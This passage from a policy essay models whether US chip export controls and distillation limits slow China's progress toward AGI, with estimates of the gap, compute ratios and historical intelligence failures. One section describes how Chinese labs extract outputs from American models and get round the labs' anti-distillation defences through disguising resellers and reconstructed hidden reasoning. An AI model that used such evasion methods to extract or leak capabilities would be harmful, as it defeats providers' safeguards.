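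When China can replace American technology matters less than people arguing over the date suggest, at least to those who expect AGI soon. If the chip ban lasts nine years instead of six, it denies China four years of progress by year ten, before any catching up, but still only one year by year three.

The amount of progress a rival loses is not the same as the length of its delay. If a rival would have reached AGI in year three but is a year of progress short at that point, it needs two more years to close the gap at half speed, so it arrives in year five, two years late.

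Putting a single average date into the formula is also a mistake. Suppose an official thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in one, three or ten years. The average is about 4.7 years, which gives 1.8 years of progress denied. But the chip ban denies nothing if AGI arrives in one year, one year of progress if it arrives in three, and half a year if it arrives in ten, once the rival has had time to catch up. The average of those is half a year. The average date overstates the benefit because the ban denies more progress at 4.7 years than at any of the three dates the official expects.

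### What a delay has to change

Slowing a rival is useful only if it changes the outcome. The delay might change who reaches AGI first or give the leader a margin it would otherwise lack. The leader might also use the time to make its systems safer and repair its defences.

In the earlier hypothetical case, where the American laboratory is six months ahead, a control that doubles its lead doesn't change who is first. A delay changes who is first only if China would otherwise have won, and nobody knows in advance whether it would have.

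Suppose the best guess of the American lead when AGI arrives is six and a half months, the midpoint of ChinaTalk's estimate of the current gap, and that the error in this guess is normally distributed. The table shows the effect of adding six months to that lead.

| What decides the outcome | Standard deviation of the guess | Chance without the delay | Chance with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
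| The United States is first | 6 months | 86% | 98% | 12 points |
| The United States is first | 3 months | 98.5% | almost 100% | 1.5 points |
| The United States leads by a year or more | 6 months | 18% | 53% | 35 points |

Someone who is confident that America is ahead, and who cares only about being first, gains almost nothing from slowing China. The same delay is worth far more to someone who thinks a narrow lead is useless but a year's lead is enough. This is one reason people who agree about the date of AGI, and even about the size of the gap, can disagree about export controls.

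If the delay doesn't change the order or the margin that matters, its value depends on how the leader uses it. Amodei writes that the question about the pause proposed in 2023 was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The same question applies to slowing China. If American laboratories continue at full speed, they will reach AGI at the same time and with the same safety research as they would have if China had not been slowed.

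If American laboratories do slow down, they lose less of their lead when a measure against China is still working. In the model, the chip ban has put China an extra year behind by year three. If American laboratories then stood still, which is more than Amodei asks, China would need two years to make up that extra year, because it would be moving at half speed. The laboratories could therefore halt for two years and still have the lead they would have had without the ban. That time is available for possible safety work only if they halt or at least slow down.

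A more modest use of the time is to improve cybersecurity, which has already been tried. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners but not to the public, because it was so good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic, the Firefox browser's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defended this kind of head start in *Jensen Huang*, an interview with the head of Nvidia. He added that computing power matters even after China catches up, since a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand.

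Huang answered that China already has enough compute to train a model like Mythos. If so, a chip ban can't delay such a model much, and *f* is close to zero in this case. But Patel's point about numbers still holds, because running a million copies takes far more chips than training one model.

A longer head start also helps only up to a point. If defenders need four months to repair their most important systems, a lead of six and a half months is already enough, and another six months adds little. If they need a year, the extra six months would give them time to finish. But more time helps only if defenders use it, and a software company that ignores warnings for six months will probably ignore them for 12.

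### A break-even test

These pieces fit into a rough test of whether a measure is worth its cost. Let *V* be the stake, meaning how much better the good outcome is than the bad one. Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives in the period when the measure makes a useful difference, and *q* the chance that the delay then changes the outcome. (These are not the *p* and *q* of earlier sections.) A measure with a total cost of *K* pays only if

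*K* < *p* × *q* × *V*.

The table gives the highest cost worth accepting when *V* is 100. The values of *q* are the three differences in the previous table.

| | *q* = 1.5% | *q* = 12% | *q* = 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 20% | 0.3 | 2.4 | 7 |
| *p* = 50% | 0.75 | 6 | 17.5 |
| *p* = 80% | 1.2 | 9.6 | 28 |

Raising the chance that AGI arrives in the useful period (*p*) from 20% to 80% multiplies the acceptable cost by four, while going from the lowest *q* to the highest multiplies it by 23. For anyone who gives the useful period a reasonable chance, whether a delay would change anything therefore matters more than the AGI forecast, although forecasts get most of the attention in this debate. The exception is someone who is sure that AGI will arrive within a year, or not before 2045. Their *p* is close to zero, and no value of *q* can make up for that.

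Commercial losses are unlikely to determine whether a chip ban is worthwhile. If the only cost were losing the $50 billion market that Huang sees in China, and *p* and *q* had their middle values, a ban would be worthwhile whenever the stake was above about $830 billion. Anyone who thinks AGI could determine which country dominates the world will value the stake far higher.

Even a very large stake doesn't justify every measure, because a measure can create dangers of its own. With the middle values, a chip ban improves the chance of a good outcome by six percentage points. If it also raised the chance of an equally bad disaster, such as a major war, by seven points, it would do more harm than good. This is true however large the stake is, because *V* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. People who call AGI an existential matter therefore have to show that their measures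 reduce existential danger overall, and a comparison with Nvidia's profits doesn't show that.

### Do short timelines strengthen the case for controls?

Most writers who connect the expected date of AGI to export controls say a near date favours controls. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats whether AGI is two or three years away or a decade or more as the core of the debate, and says controls could work well in the shorter case. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) makes the same connection to argue for looser controls. It says a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were a few years off and needed chips that only America had. But its author thought in February that AI progress had hit a wall, and saw no reason to give up the world's largest chip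 market.

The claim about a wall now looks wrong. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners two months later, and Amodei says AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer. Without the wall, the commentary's main argument for loosening controls becomes an argument for strict ones. Its other objection is that controls don't work very well, since Chinese companies have built highly capable models despite them, including one built entirely on Chinese chips. That objection is about the size of *f*, and it would be just as strong if AGI were due next year.

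The commentary relied on *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay co-written by Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence or will level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The possible answers combine into eight worlds. If superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability".

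In their other worlds, the value of controls doesn't depend only on whether superintelligence is coming. In a world without superintelligence, they still find controls valuable if copying is hard and China is racing. In a world with it, they call chip controls essentially useless if China has built a good alternative to American chips, and useful mainly for gaining time if China catches up by copying models. In the model's terms, the ease of copying determines how large *f* is and how soon *H* arrives. They advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how much damage the policy would do if that guess is wrong.

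The model's conclusion that both extremes weaken the case is close to David Manheim's in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*. He argued that if AI takes off before 2028, it is too late to change where the chips are. If progress is gradual, he expects, much as Ding does, that the countries using AI most will benefit most, whoever makes the chips. He compared export controls to a tax, since they raise the price of chips in China but smugglers will keep supplying them as long as it is very profitable.

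A commenter named Peter, who works on chip export policy, replied that the two cases leave out the years in between. He thought China was unlikely to catch up much in chipmaking before 2035, so controls matter most if AGI arrives by then. He accepted that the controls leak, and compared them with sanctions on Russian oil, which Russia still sells, but for $15 to $20 a barrel less than the international price. He added that if America keeps ten times China's compute, it can run ten times as many AI agents even when the models are equally good. By this reasoning, smuggling reduces *f*, but a government can still gain a lot from a control that is only half effective.

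Some of the disagreement came from grouping together measures that take different lengths of time to work. Manheim was writing partly about building chip factories in America, and he noted that the Taiwanese firm TSMC took five years from announcing its Arizona plant to making the first chips there. That is an *L* of five, which rules out any effect on an AGI that arrives in 2029. A ban on selling chips can leave a Chinese laboratory with fewer chips for training within a year or two, and limits on distillation could work within weeks. Manheim later added a note that another commenter, Erich Grunewald, had persuaded him that chip export controls probably do matter, although he still doubted that policy on where chips are made would.

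So a very early AGI date weakens the case only for slow measures. If blocking distillation takes about a month to work and cuts China's pace by a fifth, China loses a little over two months of progress by the end of the first year. The chip ban in the model has had no effect by then. A government that expects AGI very soon should focus on the quick measures, and one that expects it in ten years should care more about restricting chipmaking machines.

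A more radical argument is that a near date is a reason to relax the controls. A poster on the same forum, alesziegler, thinks that if superintelligence is imminent, the world needs an immediate international pause, and that competition between the United States and China is plausibly the most important obstacle to one. He finds the case for keeping the controls stronger if superintelligence is a century away, but he rejects it then too. Manheim came to a similar view about the fastest scenarios, in which he expects the main task to be global cooperation to stop loss of control, and expects fights over hardware to do more harm than good.

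In the break-even test, this is a claim about *K*. The chip ban lowers the chance of a joint pause, and that chance is worth most when AGI is near. With the middle values, the ban is worth keeping unless lifting it would raise the chance of a pause that prevents an equally bad disaster by more than six percentage points. Supporters of the ban can reasonably doubt that it would, since Trump's wish to win would still stand in the way. But someone who fears loss of control much more than Chinese domination should be willing to lift the ban for a smaller rise, because they think the pause prevents the worse of the two disasters.

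### What the model leaves out

The model treats the date of AGI as fixed, although slowing measures can move it. Astral Codex Ten points out that every chip sold to China is one that American companies can't use. A ban therefore leaves more chips for American laboratories, which could reach AGI sooner. That helps if the aim is to be first, but it leaves less time for safety work and for measures that take effect slowly.

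The model also assumes that the rival would otherwise progress at a steady pace. If AI does more and more of the research, a year of progress lost just before AGI is worth more than a year lost early on, when AI was doing little to speed up research. This favours measures that work at full strength late, and it means that a control's timing matters more than the total number of months it takes away.

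The model's biggest omission is the rival's response. It fixes the year in which substitutes arrive, but a government under more pressure may build them faster. Astral Codex Ten describes an argument that making its own chips is about China's fifth national priority, and that a very large American lead might make it the first. Suppose a harsher chip ban cuts China's pace by 70% instead of 50%, but frightens Beijing into finishing its substitutes in year four instead of year six. By year three the harsher ban has denied China 1.4 years of progress and the milder ban one year. From year six onwards the totals are 2.1 and 2.5 years, so the harsher ban is better only if AGI arrives within about five years.

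Whether Beijing would speed up is disputed. Astral Codex Ten calls the argument too clever, since China is determined to make its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. Anthropic notes that China's main programmes to build a chip industry began years before the controls. If they are right, *H* hardly depends on *f*, and the harsher ban is better in every year. But these earlier efforts don't show that Beijing was already doing as much as it could.

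Beijing could also respond in ways unrelated to chips, such as refusing to talk about safety, withholding materials that American factories need, or attacking American data centres. These responses would raise *K* without changing how much progress China is denied.

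## Whether chip controls and copying limits have slowed China

The example in the last section assumed that a chip ban halved China's pace. After four years of real controls, there is no agreed estimate of how much they have slowed China. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, and people disagree about how much of that gap the controls explain and why it isn't larger.

Washington restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, but the limits were loose enough that Nvidia could design a compliant chip, the H800, that was about as good for AI as the banned ones. Lennart Heim, an information scientist at RAND, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that Washington lost a year this way, until it updated the rules in October 2023. Washington later extended the controls to fast memory, then loosened them by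 approving sales of the H200, which Beijing has mostly refused. In November 2026 it extended them to chips rented abroad. Three bills that would tighten them further are pending in the annual defence package.

### How far behind China is

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of gap. The backward-looking gap is the time since American models were as good as Chinese models are today. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's American models. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking, because the other kind takes a forecast. But anyone who plans to spend the lead on safety work needs the forward-looking gap, and the two are equal only if China covers the distance as fast as America did.

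Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The range is wide partly because companies release models only every few weeks or months, so the gap jumps on each release day. The scores are also uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 145 in December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released ten days later, scored about 152, but Epoch's margin of error for each score spans six to eight points, roughly the difference between the two.

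Government testers disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. The UK's AI Security Institute found two Chinese models level on cyber tasks with American ones that were four to seven months older, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of those two Chinese models, about eight months behind and says the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index shows the gap holding steady. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to the latest American models, but it did worse in CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report.

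Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a very different picture. Its researchers wrote that the gap between the US and China "has effectively closed", since the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But a small lead in score can still amount to months of progress. If the best score rose by 5% a year, gaining 2.7% would take more than six months.

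All these estimates probably understate the American lead, because they date models by public release. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models inside the company for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out, and it adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) also suggested that the new restrictions might produce a gap of up to nine months. Most of the evidence fits a lead of six to nine months, with no clear trend.

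### From 16 times the compute to 13 months

A seven-month lead is short for a country with so many more chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has tried to explain this in an estimate that both ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours report. IFP starts from the gap in compute. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP thinks this should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lead close to the one that testers observe.

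80,000 Hours adds that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Four is half of the way to 16 if one counts in doublings, so the figures imply a simple rule. Each doubling of the compute ratio is worth 3.25 months, and 16 is four doublings:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio).

The answer therefore depends heavily on the ratio, and estimates of it vary widely and count different things at different times. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives seven. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, gives nine for the two countries but about 3.5 for one leading American laboratory against its Chinese counterpart. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used five in an earlier analysis.

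| Estimate | Compute ratio | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, top laboratories | 16 | 13 months |
| Parrack, whole countries | 9 | 10 months |
| The Freedom Frequency | 7 | 9 months |
| AI Futures Project | 5 | 7.5 months |
| Parrack, one laboratory against another | 3.5 | 6 months |

The last row is a serious problem for the reconstruction. If the ratio between individual laboratories is the right one, compute alone predicts a lead of six months, which is about what testers find and leaves nothing for distillation to explain. Using that ratio has some justification, because a laboratory trains a model on its own chips and several American laboratories are running much the same experiments at the same time. However, American laboratories also learn from one another, so their combined compute matters to some extent. The right ratio is probably somewhere between 3.5 and 16, a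 range wide enough to fit every position in the debate about how much copying matters.

Some of the compute also goes to serving users rather than to research. 80,000 Hours reports that ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users. And the rule uses today's ratio to estimate the lead between models that companies trained months ago, when the ratio may have been different.

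### What copying is worth

Distillation has become more valuable because companies now train models differently. They first teach a model to imitate text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work. American companies now spend more than half their compute on such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A Chinese laboratory that trains on the finished answers gets much of the benefit without having to run the failed attempts.

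IFP based its figure of 6.5 months partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. In one, a small model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that distillation works, but it is weak evidence for a figure in months. The student model was small, the test covered one subject, and DeepSeek had complete access to the teacher model. A Chinese company copying Claude is trying to raise a large model to the frontier across many skills, and usually can't see Claude's full reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as "very jagged", with huge gains in skills for which a lab lacks its own training system.

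Others have reached similar numbers. Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that American help is worth more than 6.5 months, because copying outputs is only one way of following American labs. But that is hard to reconcile with its view that the true lead is nine months. Together, the two claims imply that China would be more than 15 months behind without American help, which is more than a 16-fold compute advantage explains. If the lead is nine months and the compute advantage is worth 13 months, following recovers only four months.

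The copying is well documented, at least by American companies and agencies. In February Anthropic disclosed that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with its models, about 13 million of them by the start-up MiniMax. By September it had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. That month, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) since late 2024, probably with Beijing's knowledge. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies call this copying, known as distillation, a core part of the companies' strategies.

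China's commerce ministry denied this and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The reply has some basis, since *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But building a cheap product on a weaker model doesn't advance the frontier, so this borrowing does little for the American lead.

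### Chips, data and ideas

American chips are nearly as important to Chinese AI as distillation, the copying of model outputs, though distillation gets most of the attention. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. If Chinese companies lost all of those chips, they would have a third of that compute, and by IFP's rule they would fall about five months further behind. Distillation is equivalent to having four times as many chips, so losing it would set them back slightly more.

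Some of this hardware is legal. This year Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Smugglers bring in more. One network replaced the Nvidia labels on its chips with an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. The largest channel is renting. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding their training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there on about 300 rented servers and bring it home.

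One episode suggests that enforcement works when Washington pressures the right country. After it threatened to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. The drop doesn't show how much of the trade moved to other routes, and Chinese companies could rent chips abroad instead of importing them.

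A follower also saves money by waiting. ChinaTalk gives the example of training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new ones, which their makers often sell to anyone for far less months later. A Chinese laboratory that buys the same environments for a tenth of the price can spend the savings on something else.

Published research also helps laboratories with less compute keep up. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less compute. Washington can do less about this kind of spillover than about any other channel, but Epoch AI's essay on whether laboratories with little compute can keep up concludes that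 it probably isn't enough to close the gap.

### What the laboratories have done about it

To defend against copying, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to spot attempts at extraction. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses as attempts at copying. It says early evidence shows that copiers collect 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in fewer than 1%.

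These are the companies' own figures, and they measure data rather than the quality of Chinese models. Anthropic may give up 5 to 7% of its revenue because of the new measures, which makes it more likely that the measures have some effect. But 10% of 180 million messages is 18 million, more than all the copying Anthropic disclosed in February, when it was already alarmed. A careful copier could also lose less than the totals suggest by picking the most useful questions.

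Anthropic itself expects copiers to find ways around limits on copying. Chinese companies already buy access through "transfer stations", resellers that disguise where a request comes from, and some of these resellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly when trained on these reconstructions.

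Hiding a model's reasoning protects its coding ability least. A model that writes software has to edit files and run tests, often on the customer's own computer, where the customer can see what it does. A Chinese laboratory can collect those actions and run the code to check whether they worked. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is where Chinese laboratories have followed most closely, and it is also the skill that matters most for AI research and cyberattacks.

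The US government has mostly left companies to deal with distillation themselves. The White House published a memorandum on distillation in April, and both houses of Congress took up bills on it, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). The export bills in the defence package do not address distillation.

### Evidence that the controls have failed

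DeepSeek is the usual example, because it said it had trained its model for only $5.6 million. The American agencies reply that this figure leaves out the cost of the data it obtained by distillation. Heim adds that DeepSeek reportedly bought 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls were tight, and may also have had H800s. He argues that controls limit how many chips a country has over the long run but don't stop it from assembling enough for one good model. In ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, he compares compute to factory equipment, since a country short of it may still make an excellent product but has trouble making it in large quantities.

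This is a reasonable defence, but it makes it hard to show that the controls have failed, because good Chinese models don't count as evidence against them. A Chinese chip industry large enough to replace imports could. DeepSeek moved in that direction with its latest model, which customers can run entirely on Chinese chips. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that eight Chinese chipmakers adapted their products to the model on the day of its release, though DeepSeek probably used some Nvidia chips to train it. Running the model on Chinese chips still helps China, because each one that serves customers frees an American chip for training.

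Huawei's output of AI chips is still tiny compared with American production. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, or 1 to 2% of the 6.89 million from American companies. Chinese chipmakers are also short of fast memory. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

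In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on a range of measures, but they did not expect China to overtake the West soon.

China generates about twice as much electricity as America, which lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips cheaply. But Qian points out that spare power is of little use to a company without chips.

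### What nobody can observe

Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing today's gap between American and Chinese AI with what the gap would have been without the controls. The record before they began in October 2022 doesn't help, because ChatGPT came out the following month and there was hardly an AI race before then. A source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

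AI Futures Project thinks the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones. Together, these differences give American companies 6.4 times as much compute, or a lead of almost nine months by IFP's rule. On this rough estimate, the higher price accounts for about two of those months and the lower spending for the rest.

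If Chinese companies would have spent the same without the controls, the controls have slowed China by only about two months. But the companies would surely have spent more, because they could have bought better chips, and Huang's talk of a $50 billion market implies much unmet demand. They still would not have matched American spending. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and American private investment in AI in 2025 was more than 20 times China's disclosed total, although state funding makes the Chinese figure too low. Roughly two to six months seems a fair guess for the effect of the controls, with wide margins of error.

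The controls may also have encouraged the copying that offsets them. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good data led some laboratories to distil Claude instead of building their own systems. If so, the distillation that recovers 6.5 months is partly a response to the controls, so one can't add the two effects as if they were independent.

ByteDance may provide a cleaner test of how much distillation matters. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because he wants to avoid trouble with Washington and thinks copying can help a company catch up but rarely get ahead. If ByteDance obeys the ban and still keeps pace with its Chinese rivals, distillation matters less than IFP thinks.

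### Could the United States slow down alone?

The same estimates are relevant to ChinaTalk's claim that the United States could slow down alone while giving up less than many people expect. If American companies accepted limits on their compute, or on the use of AI to do AI research, ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a good part of its lead but not all of it. If the companies kept building but held finished models back for longer, ChinaTalk expects the United States would keep its lead and perhaps widen it.

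IFP's numbers allow a simple test of the first version. Suppose China would be 13 months behind if it relied on its own work, and that this work continues at its normal speed. The table shows how the lead changes as American laboratories fall further behind their normal schedule. One column assumes that copying always saves China 6.5 months, and the other that it always halves the gap. Copying can bring China level but can't put it ahead.

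| American progress given up | Gap without copying | Lead if copying is worth 6.5 months | Lead if copying halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 4 months | 9 months | 2.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 12 months | 1 month | None | 0.5 months |
| 18 months | China ahead by 5 | China ahead by 5 | China ahead by 5 |

At least in the last column, a four-month slowdown leaves "much of the lead" intact. A year-long slowdown uses up practically all of it, but China would only have drawn level by then. Amodei's rule that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead would allow 6.5 months of pacing, but on these numbers China could not pass them for 13 months. That would leave room for one year of extra safety work, but not two.

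The cushion depends on the figure of 13 months. With a compute ratio of 3.5, China would be about six months behind on its own, and would overtake an American laboratory that gave up more than six months. The table also assumes, too generously, that copying doesn't speed up China's own research. A laboratory that has distilled a strong coding model can use it to write code for its experiments, which is why tilmanr and Schaeffer count help from American models among China's American-derived capabilities.

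Limits on compute may slow AI development less than they seem to. By IFP's rule, American laboratories that gave up half their compute would face a one-time delay of 3.25 months. Astral Codex Ten expects ordinary safety rules to cost 1 or 2%, which would mean a delay of three days at most. These estimates hold only while compute determines how good a model can be at a given time. If AI does most of the research, compute determines how fast models improve, and the delay grows every month.

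Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times a rival's compute does research about 1.9 times as fast, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. By that rule, a laboratory that halved its compute would work at 71% of its old speed. It would lose 3.5 months in the first year, much as IFP's rule predicts, but the loss would grow to seven months by the end of the second.

Parrack nevertheless thinks the United States has room for pacing, because he expects its advantage in compute to outlast its lead of a few months in models. An American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's speed using under a third of its compute for research, leaving the rest for safety, security and customers. He also thinks pacing may slow laboratories only a little, since accidents have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Pacing would, in his view, also give laboratories time to protect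 themselves from spies, who could wipe out the whole lead overnight.

He lists several objections, including that China might pool its compute while American companies could not, and that the export controls might fail during the slowdown. By his numbers, merging four Chinese laboratories of similar size would cancel a 3.5-fold advantage. The argument for pacing alone therefore depends more on chip controls than on distillation limits, and it is hard to reconcile with selling chips to keep China dependent on American technology.

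Holding back finished models, the second version, looks better in ChinaTalk's illustration. If following American companies saves Chinese laboratories six months, and those companies delay each release by six more, the laboratories lose six months of new models to learn from and the balance hardly changes. But the delay doesn't stop theft, hiring or the sale of training data. Interconnected argues that some Chinese laboratories distil mainly to fix a shortage of data quickly, so a long interruption would give them a reason to build their own supply. Capabilities also keep growing inside the company, so holding models back gives no protection against an accident there, which Amodei fears most.

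On most of these estimates, it is therefore possible to slow down a little without losing the lead over China, and on the more favourable ones it is possible to slow down for a year. A government that tried this would need to notice when China was about to catch up. Its best measurements are available only after a model's release, and they already differ by two or three months on the size of the current gap, a large part of such a small lead.

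## How well a rival's timeline can be known

Tests of released models put China roughly six to nine months behind the United States. The case for slowing China also requires a forecast of when China would reach AGI without interference, and that date depends partly on how hard China is trying. Governments have had to make such judgements about rivals' secret projects before, and some of the most important were badly wrong.

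### Three estimates that failed

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a powerful new kind of bomb was conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum physics. Many scientists in Britain and America assumed they were starting behind. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb first, cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak.

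Germany was never close to building an atomic bomb. By early 1942 its army had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists went on with small reactor experiments that never sustained a chain reaction. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little they had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, left soon afterwards, but hardly anyone followed him. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

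Fearing a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. But for years afterward, the Allies had little direct evidence of a bomb project and mistakenly kept inferring one from Germany's physicists and uranium, and from what they would have done in its place.

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Americans came to fear a missile gap that did not exist. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In early 1960 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the gap. American satellites then began to photograph Soviet territory, and by September 1961 the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25 launchers, still above the true number of about four.

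Analysts worked out how many missiles Soviet industry could build and assumed that Moscow would build that many. But the first Soviet missile was clumsy to fuel and launch, so Moscow built only a few and waited for a better one. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, argued for the highest estimates.

The West made the opposite error about Soviet biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug and vaccine institutes that developed weapons in secret. Some former insiders say the whole programme employed up to 60,000 people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Moscow blamed tainted meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. The West learned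 the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

The Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspections, and a vaccine factory looks much like a biological weapons factory. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it doubted their military value, and that doubt made it harder to believe that Moscow valued them so much.

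Assuming that a rival thinks as you do can therefore mislead in either direction. It made Germany look more dangerous than it was and the Soviet biological programme less dangerous than it was. Better evidence corrected all three estimates, but only the missiles could be counted from above. The evidence on Germany came from captured papers, and the evidence on the Soviet biological programme came from a defector. A large AI data centre, like a missile launcher, is easy to photograph, but the work a laboratory does inside it is harder to observe, as Biopreparat's was.

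### Is China racing to AGI?

Some American estimates of China's intentions have come from people who stood to gain from them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold its services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

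Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, argued in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the argument more briefly that year in an op-ed for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. Their evidence concerns what China spends, whether it concentrates its resources, and what its officials say.

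Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by this spring, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chan told Congress in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion this year. The Chinese state's fund for AI start-ups is worth $8.2 billion, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025).

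Low spending is weak evidence of low ambition in a country that cannot buy all the chips it wants. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, tells Transformer that betting everything on compute would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, the export controls may be part of the reason China doesn't appear to be racing, and relaxing them because it isn't racing might lead it to start.

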